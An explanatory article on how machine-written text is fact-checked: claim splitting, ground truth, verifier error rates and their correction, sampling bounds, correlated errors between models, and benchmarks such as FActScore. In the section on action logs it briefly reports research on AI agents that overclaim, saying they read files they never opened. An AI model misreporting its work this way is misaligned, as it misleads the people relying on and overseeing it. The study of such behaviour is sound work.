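# Checking machine-written text against the facts, and what labels do for readers

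## What it means to check a machine-written claim

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use them to summarise documents, explain software, describe what happens inside other neural networks, and report on tasks the models have carried out. Checking such text means comparing each statement with what it describes. This usually takes far longer than generating the text, so people use much of it before anyone has checked it.

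*Factcheck-Bench* (2023), an early collection of fact-checked model answers, reports that one attentive person needs more than four hours to check a document of about 400 words, with most of that time spent finding evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues paid three professional annotators to check 1,913 statements from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Each statement cost about $7.50 to check, and the average answer contained 11.3 statements, so it cost roughly $85 to check an answer that a model writes in seconds. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the same imbalance in scientific peer review, where machines can now produce manuscripts quickly but experts have no more time to review them than before.

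Fluent wording is little help in deciding where to look for errors. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that polished prose was once a rough sign of competence because it took effort to produce, and that language models have removed that effort. In its study, 81 readers rated summaries with no hint of which to trust. The fabricated summaries averaged 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. Programmers report something similar about clean-looking code, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), but this evidence comes from blog posts and forum threads, so it shows what programmers believe.

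### Claims, sources and truth

A *claim* is a single statement that could be true or false by itself. Sentences are poor units for checking because one sentence often contains several claims, some of which may be true and others false. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three claims. Splitting a text into claims also means restoring the context each one needs. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of an answer that calls the emperor penguin the "tallest", a word that can be checked only once it is expanded to the full claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Some sentences contain nothing to check. The rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026)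 exclude opinions, instructions and speculation, but keep reported speech, because one can check that an economist predicted a recession without knowing whether it will happen.

The *ground truth* for a claim is what someone checks it against, such as a document, a running program or a log. The *verifier* is the person, program or model that compares the two and gives a verdict. A claim is *true* if things are as it describes them. It is *supported* if it follows from a given source, even if the source is wrong.

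A claim can be supported and false. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, imagines a passage according to which water has a smell. A summary that repeats this has the passage's full support, and it is wrong. (The benchmark itself uses the passage for the reverse point, that a summary calling water odourless would be correct and would still depart from its source.)

A claim can also be true but unsupported by its source. In an example from *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), a news article refers only to "Mr Juncker", but a model's summary adds his first name and his title, European Commission President. Both details are correct, though neither is in the article. Across 800 summaries, the same model, a fairly old one, produced 862 names, dates and numbers that the source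 did not support. Of these, 441 were correct and 421 were either wrong or impossible to confirm. A verifier that treated every unsupported detail as an error would therefore have been mistaken about half of them.

Two complications affect almost any verdict. Whether a claim is true can depend on the date, so Niwa and colleagues date every label; the answers to 46% of their questions can change. The evidence also often doesn't show whether a claim is true or false. Their annotators nearly always had pages that looked relevant, but they marked 559 of the 1,913 claims as having too little information to support or refute them, which is different from showing that the claims are false.

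It isn't always clear whether a document supports a claim. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates sentences that a document states outright from sentences that merely follow from it, and has another label for cases that could be considered either supported or fabricated. Perez had a human annotator and a language model label the same 2,203 claims by source and correctness, and the two agreed on 85% of them. When he reduced the labels to acceptable or wrong, agreement rose to 91.6%. That is decent, but it leaves enough disagreement to obscure small differences between error rates.

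A description is *faithful* when it matches the particular thing it describes. Papers use the term differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source the model received, which amounts to support. *HalluLens* (2025) also counts the model's training data as a source, so an outdated fact can be consistent with its source and wrong about the present. The first, narrower sense is the useful one for programs, networks and past actions, which may have no source text to check a description against.

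### One description, six claims

Suppose a company runs this small clean-up program every week:

```
LIMIT = 30

def clean(folder):
    if not exists(folder):
        return 0
    removed = 0
    for file in files_in(folder):
        if age_in_days(file) > LIMIT:
            write_log("deleting", file)
            delete(file)
            removed = removed + 1
    return removed
```

A model writes the following description for the company's records:

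> The program deletes files from a folder once they are more than 30 days old. If the folder does not exist, it stops with an error. It last ran on Sunday, when it removed 212 files. Its purpose is to keep the company within its data-retention policy.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The program deletes files from a folder | Reading the code |
| The age limit is 30 days | Reading the code, including the part that works out a file's age |
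| It stops with an error if the folder does not exist | Running it on a missing folder |
| It last ran on Sunday | Reading the log |
| It removed 212 files in that run | Reading the log, then looking in the folder |
| Its purpose is to satisfy the data-retention policy | Asking whoever wrote or ordered it |

The number 30 is in the code, but these lines do not show how `age_in_days` counts. If it counts from the last edit, the program will keep a five-year-old file that someone changed yesterday, and "more than 30 days old" is at best imprecise. The claim about the missing folder is false, because the program returns zero and ends silently. The claim sounds reasonable because it might well be true of other clean-up programs, but it is unfaithful to this one. The program writes each log line before it deletes the file, so the 212 lines show only that it attempted 212 deletions, since one that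 failed without an error would leave the same line.

*Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) examined 540 comments that three models had written for Java code and sorted one model's errors by kind. One comment said the code signals an error when it actually returns the value "not a number". Another described details that the returned object did not contain, which a reader could discover only by opening a second piece of code. A third presented every compression method in a list as available, although the developer's own comment limited the choice to four and the surrounding code did not show that limit.

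Errors about intention, like that last one, are hard for any automatic test to catch because only the developer knows what was intended. If a model also wrote the program, there may be nobody who knows. Practitioners in the sample that Agarwal and colleagues studied complain that they have nobody to ask why machine-written code is the way it is. The best remaining ground truth for the sixth claim would then be the instruction given to the model, if anyone kept it.

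### What each kind of ground truth can settle

A verifier can check whether documents support a claim, but the documents themselves may be wrong. The verifier can only deal with this by deciding beforehand which ones to trust. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains, drawn from official domain registries, a newspaper association, stock-exchange listings and Wikipedia's references. This makes the choice of sources repeatable, but an error on a government page would still carry over into the verdict.

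A verifier can check a claim about a program by running the program and watching what happens, rather than deciding whether to trust the claim. The result holds only for the inputs tried. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) explains that running a trained decision-making model on an altered input proves what the model chooses in that case, but that a collection of such results still doesn't explain why it chooses as it does.

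Descriptions of a neural network's internal state are harder to test. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents the network's state at one point in its computation. Researchers can record it exactly, but the recording doesn't show what the numbers mean. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has trained pairs of models in which one turns an activation into English and the other rebuilds the activation from the English alone. The pair scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a high score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, which it could do without describing what the activation represents.

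Some evidence supports the objection. Reconstruction improves during training, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of demonstrably false claims about the network's input in the same method's descriptions does not fall. Some tests of such descriptions are also too easy. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model could perform competitively on them using a reconstruction of the input text. Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that alter the network's internal state and observe its behaviour. In one case, researchers suspected that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas was representing "Texas" before answering "Austin". When they replaced that component with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

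A record of an AI agent's actions, such as a log of every file it opened, shows whether the agent took a step it reported. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having "touched" a file if it received even one line found in no other file, a deliberately generous rule. If an agent reports having read a file but received no such line, the report is false, whatever the reason. Touching a file doesn't prove that the agent read it, however, because seeing one line of a thousand is enough to count. The log also doesn't show whether the work was any good, so Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and counted how many the agents reported.

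### Authorship, checking and correctness

Who or what wrote a text, whether anyone checked it, and whether it is correct are separate questions. A *provenance label*, a visible or hidden mark that gives a text's origin, addresses only the first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that labels on generated code neither establish that the code is defective nor verify any of it. Readers may have to take even the stated authorship on trust. C2PA (2025), the body responsible for a technical standard for signed provenance records, states that its records indicate only whether the provenance data are well formed and free of tampering, not whether they are true.

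In software, the amount of checking can change while authorship stays the same. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, more than half of the agent-written code changes accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the rate for changes written by people. A label reading "written by an AI agent" would have been equally accurate throughout. The figures also depend on what counts as a check. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. A second model's approval raises a similar problem, because repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence, as *Managing Verification Debt* points out.

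Checking does not guarantee correctness. One colleague could read the description of the clean-up program, find it sensible and approve it with the false sentence about the missing folder still in it. Another could run the program and correct the sentence. Both descriptions would carry the same label. How far a reader should discount the text depends on how often text of that kind is wrong and on what the check could catch.

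### Measuring a verifier

A verifier can err by passing a wrong claim or by flagging a correct one. Its *detection rate* is the share of wrong claims it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct claims it flags. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing where all the errors are, so researchers often plant them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), several reviewing models together found 56.7% of the planted errors, as counted by an automatic matching program. But planted errors may differ from natural ones. Cao and colleagues mention earlier work that found a large gap between artificial errors and those that summarising models make.

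A checker's detection rate and false-alarm rate each mean little without the other. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a simple checker that looks for each number in an AI-written research paper among the recorded results. The checker passed essentially every number that came from the source the AI-written paper implied, so its false-alarm rate was close to zero. It also passed 87% of the numbers that did not, so its detection rate was only 13%. A large enough set of results will contain a match for almost any number, and the checker accepted 88% of the deliberately false numbers it was given.

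*Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. Kang and colleagues built a verifier that has a model write tests from a code comment, runs them, and scores the comment by the results. At one setting, it would remove 46% of the comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour and keep 72% of the correct ones, so the false-alarm rate is 28%. If 200 of 1,000 comments were wrong, which is close to the share they found for GPT-4, the verifier would remove 92 wrong comments and 224 correct ones, giving a precision of about 29%.

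| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comments | 92 | 108 | 200 |
| Correct comments | 224 | 576 | 800 |
| Total | 316 | 684 | 1,000 |

The check's precision is 29% (92 of 316 flags), so about seven flags in ten are false alarms. The comments that pass are still wrong 16% of the time, compared with 20% before the check.

Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of claims that are wrong before any check. If only 20 of the 1,000 comments were wrong, the same verifier would flag about 9 of them and about 274 correct ones, and its precision would drop to 3%. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports this effect for language models used to detect false citations. It concludes that these models are useful mainly where false citations are common or where a person reviews the flags afterwards.

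## How far unchecked text should be believed

Readers rarely have a verdict on every claim in a machine-written text, but they can work out how much of it to believe if they know roughly how often such text is wrong and which errors any check it has passed could have caught. The calculations are short, and most of the problems with them come from their assumptions, especially the assumption that errors occur independently of one another.

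### How small error rates add up

If a text makes 50 claims, each 98% likely to be right, it will contain one wrong claim on average. If errors are independent, the chance that all 50 claims are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so nearly two in three such texts contain at least one error.

| Chance that each claim is right | All of 10 right | All of 50 right | All of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
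| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A better model improves whole texts less than it improves single claims, because a long text has many chances to contain an error. If the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, each claim is a third less likely to be false, but the share of 50-claim texts with at least one error falls only from 78% to 64%, a relative drop of about 19%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a similar pattern in real answers. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The test used prompts where users had already flagged factual errors, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

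Errors in a text are usually not independent, because its claims often share a source and one misread document can spoil several of them. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more texts entirely correct and puts more errors in the rest. An average of one error per text could mean that one text in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none.

However, claim-level and text-level figures may count different things, so a gap between them doesn't prove that errors cluster. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives an error rate of 4.5% for claims by GPT-5's reasoning version, with 7.2 correct claims per response. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one wrong claim. The chart shows 4.8%, but that figure counts only responses with a *major* error.

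The share of fully supported texts can also look high because most of the content has been deleted. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had two small, older models answer questions from retrieved documents. Depending on the model and the questions, between 56% and 76% of the answers were fully supported. The researchers then deleted claims that matched the documents poorly. At the strictest setting, more than 95% of answers contained no unsupported claim, but that figure includes empty answers. On one set of questions, fewer than 10% of GPT-4o-mini's answers kept any claims, and only 72% of those were fully supported.

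### What a verifier's verdict is worth

Suppose that 10% of claims are wrong, and that a verifier flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are wrong, and the verifier flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. It therefore flags 170 claims, or 17% of the total, and about 47% of those are wrong. Of the 830 claims it passes, 20, or about 2.4%, are wrong.

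Deleting every flagged claim would remove more correct claims than wrong ones, as with Kang and colleagues' verifier. A claim that passes the check is about a quarter as likely to be wrong as it was before. But if errors are independent, a text of 50 claims that have all passed still has only a 30% chance of being entirely correct.

### Recovering the error rate from the flags

Someone who saw only the flags might report that 17% of the claims were wrong, when the true figure is 10%. The flags mix wrong claims with correct ones:

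```
flagged share = error rate × detection rate
              + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate
```

Solving for the error rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which its two namesakes published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

```
error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate)
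             / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
```

With the numbers above, this is (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 10%, which is the true share. With this verifier, the uncorrected share is too high when fewer than a third of the claims are wrong and too low when more than a third are.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on simulated data. The verifier caught 70% of wrong answers and flagged 10% of correct ones, and they estimated both rates from 200 answers with known labels. Confidence intervals built from the raw verdicts almost always missed the true accuracy. Intervals that used the corrected figure and accounted for uncertainty in both rates contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

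The correction becomes unstable when the detection rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between them. A weak verifier might flag 30% of wrong claims and 18% of correct ones. If 10% of claims are wrong, it will flag 19.2% of all claims. An analyst who believes the false-alarm rate is 20%, a mistake of only two points, will calculate an error rate of −8%. The same mistake with the stronger verifier would give 7.4%, which is too low but still usable.

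Impossible values occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a check for recommended items that did not exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue of films, one of the verifier's two rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. The verifier in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which looked for similar comments by different peer reviewers, was much better, with a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. When it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the study set the corrected figure to zero. This is sensible, but a corrected figure of zero doesn't show that there were no similar pairs.

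When errors are rare, false alarms can account for every flag. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates from automatic labels that about 8.6 in 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. Even if there were no violations, a labeller could produce that figure by wrongly flagging fewer than one harmless turn in 10,000. The card warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and it relies mainly on comparisons between models.

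A checker with a low detection rate can make faults look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that checked AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If it flagged one case in ten, between 29% and 56% of cases could be faulty, though the study treats this range as a rough illustration. When the checker flagged nothing, that result put no limit on the true fault rate.

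The correction also assumes that the verifier performs equally well on the text at hand and on the text used to measure it. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the error rate changes, as long as the detection and false-alarm rates stay fixed, but those rates may change too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one model judge two others' answers to exam questions and measured the gap between its detection and false-alarm rates. The gap was similar for both models' answers in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67) but not in biology (0.18 and 0.53). When Fiedler used rates from one model's answers to correct a comparison of both, one biology comparison ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

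Measuring a verifier's accuracy also requires hand-checked claims, which could instead be used to estimate the error rate directly. In the running example, 200 randomly chosen, hand-checked claims would estimate the 10% error rate with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the same 200 claims were used to measure the verifier, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, however many more claims the verifier checked. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a verifier equally good at recognising wrong and correct claims would need to be right about 93% of the time before using the hand-checked claims to measure it gave the better estimate. They tested seven models on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and none was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

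### Checking a random sample

Suppose someone draws 100 claims at random from a large collection, checks them all reliably and finds no errors. The 95% upper bound on the collection's error rate is then about 3%, because if 3% of the claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.97^100, or slightly under 5%, and a higher error rate would make it smaller still. In general, a sample of *n* claims with no errors gives a bound of about 3/*n*, so a bound of 1% requires 300 error-free claims and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000. At the $7.50 a claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, checking those samples would cost $2,250 and $22,500. One error among the first 100 claims would raise the bound from 3% to about 4.7%.

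The bound applies to the collection as a whole and doesn't make any particular text safe to believe. If 3% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, only about 22% of texts with 50 claims would be entirely correct.

The upper bound also depends on how the checker draws the sample. Checking ten claims from each of ten documents is quicker than checking one claim from each of 100, because the checker has fewer sources to read. But if a misread source makes every claim in a document wrong, ten documents with no errors count as only ten observations, and the upper bound is 26%. Errors seldom cluster so completely. The usual adjustment divides the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims taken from each document and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same document. With ten claims per document and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 claims are equivalent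 to about 36 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 8%.

Drawing only one claim from each of many documents mostly avoids the problem. If several claims come from the same document, the analysis has to treat the document as the unit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by redrawing whole papers from its set of 82 and recalculating the result, 10,000 times in all, so its intervals reflect differences between papers.

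No adjustment of this kind can correct for a sample that isn't random. Suppose 80% of claims are easy to check and 1% of those are wrong, while the other 20% are hard to check and 15% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.8%. A checker who skips the hard claims and checks 100 easy ones will find no errors more than a third of the time, and will then report an upper bound on the overall error rate that is too low.

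A test can also overstate how often a model makes mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warns that error rates in this sample are expected to be much higher than in ordinary use. Such a sample can help to compare two models, but not to estimate how often a reader should expect a mistake. The same card reports that the model never attacked two decoy systems planted in difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI notes that this result is limited evidence about other tasks, and more runs of the same exercises would not change that.

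### When a second model agrees

Asking another model to check the text is far cheaper than checking a sample by hand. But its agreement is weaker evidence that the text is correct if it makes the same mistakes as the writer.

If the earlier verifier, which caught 80% of errors, shared the misconceptions behind half of the writer's 100 wrong claims, it would pass all 50 of those and 10 of the other 50. The error rate among the claims it passes would rise from 2.4% to 6.9%. Adding two more verifiers with the same misconceptions, and keeping only the claims that all three pass, would give 7.1%. The extra verifiers would catch nearly all the errors they don't share, but their false alarms would also remove correct claims, so the shared errors would make up a slightly larger part of what is left. If the three verifiers made entirely independent mistakes, the error rate would be about 0.1%.

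Models share mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may come from options that would tempt anybody, but whatever the cause, a reader who asks a second model for confirmation can get the same mistake again. Kim and colleagues also used models as answer keys for other models and found that each one overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

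Even accurate models from different companies can make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better. Each model was right on 91–93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For two models that are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

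Hossain and colleagues calculate how much information is lost when models' votes are correlated, using the same formula that adjusts a clustered sample. Each pair of answers is treated as a document, and the models as the claims in it. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent ones. This number describes how much the votes overlap but doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and the correlation might differ for fact-checking, which is a different task. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the three models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

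Voting can also be less accurate than relying on the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the votes didn't show which model to trust.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the labels two people had settled on. Before that, the two people had agreed with each other less than the models did, so part of the gap may exist because the cases were hard to label. Still, high agreement between the models was a poor guide to whether a person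 would accept their answers.

Checking a text with a model that differs from the one that wrote it should help somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models in pairs, using a compression program to measure how much the two models' responses had in common. The most dissimilar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues likewise found very little correlation (0.07) between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote that combined them with the three leading models and three Gemini models was less accurate than a vote of the three leading models alone.

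Agreement between models can be good evidence when they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can select correct answers to reasoning problems better than models trained to score the reasoning step by step. According to its analysis, the decisive condition is low correlation between the models' errors. A company that wants to use a second model as a checker should therefore measure how many of the writing model's actual mistakes it catches. Tests on planted errors, or on errors from other sources, may not reveal misconceptions the two models share.

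### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the time and effort of checking. If the check would catch only some errors, its expected benefit shrinks in proportion.

A meeting summary might list the next call for Tuesday. If there is a 2% chance that the day is wrong and a mistake would waste $20 of people's time, the expected harm is 40 cents, so a $5 check isn't worth it. The clean-up program's description includes the claim that the program stops with an error when its folder is missing. If the company relies on that error to learn that clean-ups have stopped, and keeping old data by accident would cost it $50,000, then a 2% chance that the claim is wrong means an expected harm of $1,000. Running the program once on a missing folder might cost $15 of an engineer's time. Even a check that had only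 a 50% chance of catching a wrong claim would be worth $500.

An automatic verifier can help identify which claims are worth a more expensive check. With the verifier described earlier, 47% of flagged claims and 2.4% of passed claims are wrong. If a reliable human check costs $7.50, it is worth paying for on a flagged claim when an error would do more than about $16 of harm, and on a passed claim when an error would do more than about $311 of harm. Without the verifier, the threshold would be $75 for every claim.

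Whether a claim is worth checking also depends on how many people will use the text. If a claim is 2% likely to be wrong and the mistake would lose each of 1,000 readers $1, no single reader has reason to spend $7.50 checking it. But their combined expected loss is $20, so one check by the publisher would be worthwhile. The publisher may still skip it, because the readers bear the loss.

### The right discount

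A reader who won't check a text must decide how much to believe it. The *discount* is how much the reader lowers that belief because of the text's label. *Discernment* is how much more the reader believes true claims than false ones, on average. An appropriate discount makes average belief in labelled text match the text's accuracy without reducing discernment.

Suppose 90% of the claims in a labelled text are true. Without the label, a reader gives the true claims an average probability of 97% and the false ones 77%. Average belief is then 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77%, or 95%, which is five points too high, and discernment is 20 points. The reader might respond to the label in any of these ways:

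| Response | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Average belief | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 97% | 77% | 95% | 20 points |
| Gives every claim the same probability | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Distrusts the text heavily | 70% | 50% | 68% | 20 points |
| Lowers every belief by five points | 92% | 72% | 90% | 20 points |

A reader who gives every claim the same probability can have the right average level of belief, but can't tell true claims from false ones and so doesn't know which to check first. A heavily distrustful reader can still tell them apart as well as before, but acts as though 32% of the text were wrong when only 10% is, and will ignore a lot of good information. A reader who lowers every belief by five percentage points has the right average and can still tell true claims from false ones.

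A label on a whole text doesn't show which claims are wrong, so it can't justify much more than lowering belief in all of them evenly. Discernment can rise only if the label leads the reader to read more carefully or to check. Discernment can also fall slightly without the reader's judgement getting worse. If the reader scaled down every belief by the same proportion, lowering the average from 95% to 90%, discernment would shrink to about 19 points, but the reader would still rank the claims in the same order.

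The right discount also depends on whether the text has been checked and on the mix of true and false claims in it. If the claims had all passed the verifier described earlier, 97.6% of them would be true, and a reader who started at 95% should believe them slightly more. In an experiment where half the claims are false, the reader who believes true claims at 92% and false ones at 72% would have an average belief of 82% and look far too trusting. The same reader would be right on average about the text this label usually accompanies.

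## Tests that compare text with documents

The most common way to test machine-written text is to compare it with documents, such as an encyclopaedia, web pages or the sources the text cites. Most of these tests follow the same steps and produce a percentage, which depends heavily on how the tester splits the text into claims and on who decides which claims are correct.

### From a paragraph to a score

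Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary lighthouse:

> The Marlow lighthouse opened in 1871. Its architect, Ada Finch, also built the town's harbour wall. The lighthouse is 34 metres tall and became automatic in 1988.

The tester, usually a program that calls a language model, splits the paragraph into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "It is 34 metres tall" comes straight after a mention of the harbour wall, so a careless rewrite would give the wall's height instead of the lighthouse's. The tester then looks for evidence. Suppose it finds only a local history book, which matches the paragraph on the opening, the architect and the height, but dates the automation to 1986 and doesn't mention who built the wall.

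| Claim | What the book contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Marlow lighthouse opened in 1871 | The same year | Supported |
| Ada Finch was the lighthouse's architect | The same name | Supported |
| Ada Finch built Marlow's harbour wall | Nothing | No evidence |
| The Marlow lighthouse is 34 metres tall | The same height | Supported |
| The Marlow lighthouse became automatic in 1988 | A different year, 1986 | Contradicted |

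The usual score is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

```
score = supported claims / all claims = 3 / 5 = 60%
```

Many tests merge "no evidence" and "contradicted" into "unsupported", as this formula does. A test that left out the "no evidence" claims would give the same paragraph 3/4, or 75%. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so the first sentence alone would score 100%. Because the score counts verdicts, the other 40% can't be treated as an error rate without the correction for an imperfect verifier.

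### How splitting changes the score

A tester could check the lighthouse paragraph sentence by sentence, failing any sentence that contains an unsupported claim. Another could split it more finely and add that Marlow has a lighthouse, that the lighthouse had an architect, and that it is now automatic. The paragraph and the evidence stay the same, but the score more than doubles:

| Unit | Supported | Score |
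|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Claims | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Claims, including the three obvious ones | 6 of 8 | 75% |

Real texts show gaps of a similar size. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and short factual texts, and used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare them all with Wikipedia. Gemini's own biographies scored 72% by claim and 46% by sentence, although only the claim figure leaves out subjective claims. The texts had about five claims per sentence, so if errors were independent, only about 20% of sentences would be entirely correct. The actual figure of 46% suggests that errors cluster in some sentences, although uneven sentence lengths could explain part of the difference.

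Verdicts are more consistent when graders judge individual claims instead of whole sentences, because a sentence can be partly right. When Bouchard and colleagues had a second model repeat some of the grading, the two models agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences.

Splitting a sentence into many small claims can make the verdict on the whole sentence less accurate. If a sentence passes only when all its claims pass, each extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, a correct sentence split into two claims passes about 90% of the time, and one split into ten passes about 60% of the time.

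*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compared two sets of instructions for splitting a text into claims, using the same small model and the same verifier for both. One set produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and the other 8.3. Verification was more accurate with fewer claims, scoring 69.8 instead of 65.5 on *macro-F1*, a scale up to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported text. The instructions also differed in what they told the model to leave out, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference. The study then trained a splitter partly on whether the verifier reached the right verdict. This splitter produced 8.1 claims on average and raised the score to 71.8.

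Testers sometimes check the splitting step separately. Two of the researchers in Bouchard's study compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from, and 409 matched. Thirteen of the matching claims were hard to understand without the surrounding text. The splitter missed three claims. This is good evidence that the splitter rarely adds or omits claims in biographies and basic reference facts, but weaker evidence for research reports, whose sentences are longer and more heavily qualified.

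The check also doesn't test whether a claim is true, since a false statement copied accurately from a response counts as a match. It doesn't test whether the splitter chose the right level of detail either, so both the five-claim and eight-claim versions of the lighthouse paragraph would pass.

### Verifiers that decide what to search for

Min and colleagues established this kind of scoring in 2023 with FActScore, which reports the share of a text's small factual claims that a trusted source supports. In 2024 SAFE added web searches, and VeriScore counted only claims that someone could check. All three verify each claim separately, so they repeatedly look up the same people and events. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 107 searches per text for SAFE, 36 for FActScore and 19 for VeriScore.

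Several 2026 systems are agents, in which a model decides what to search for and when it has enough evidence. EAVer groups claims about the same subject. If it is confident about the whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note of what it found, and uses that note for every claim in the group. To teach a small model this procedure, Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 produce 1,447 worked examples with access to the correct verdicts.

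They tested the result on two collections of labelled claims. VeriFastScore, which shares its name with a verifier, resembles the training examples. FaStFact-Bench is a different collection that people labelled. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result on VeriFastScore first, then on FaStFact-Bench.

| Verifier | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 65 / 65 | 43% / 53% |
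| SAFE | 106.9 | 63 / 62 | 36% / 34% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63 / 61 | 45% / 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 71 / 65 | 62% / 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 65 / 72 | 31% / 58% |
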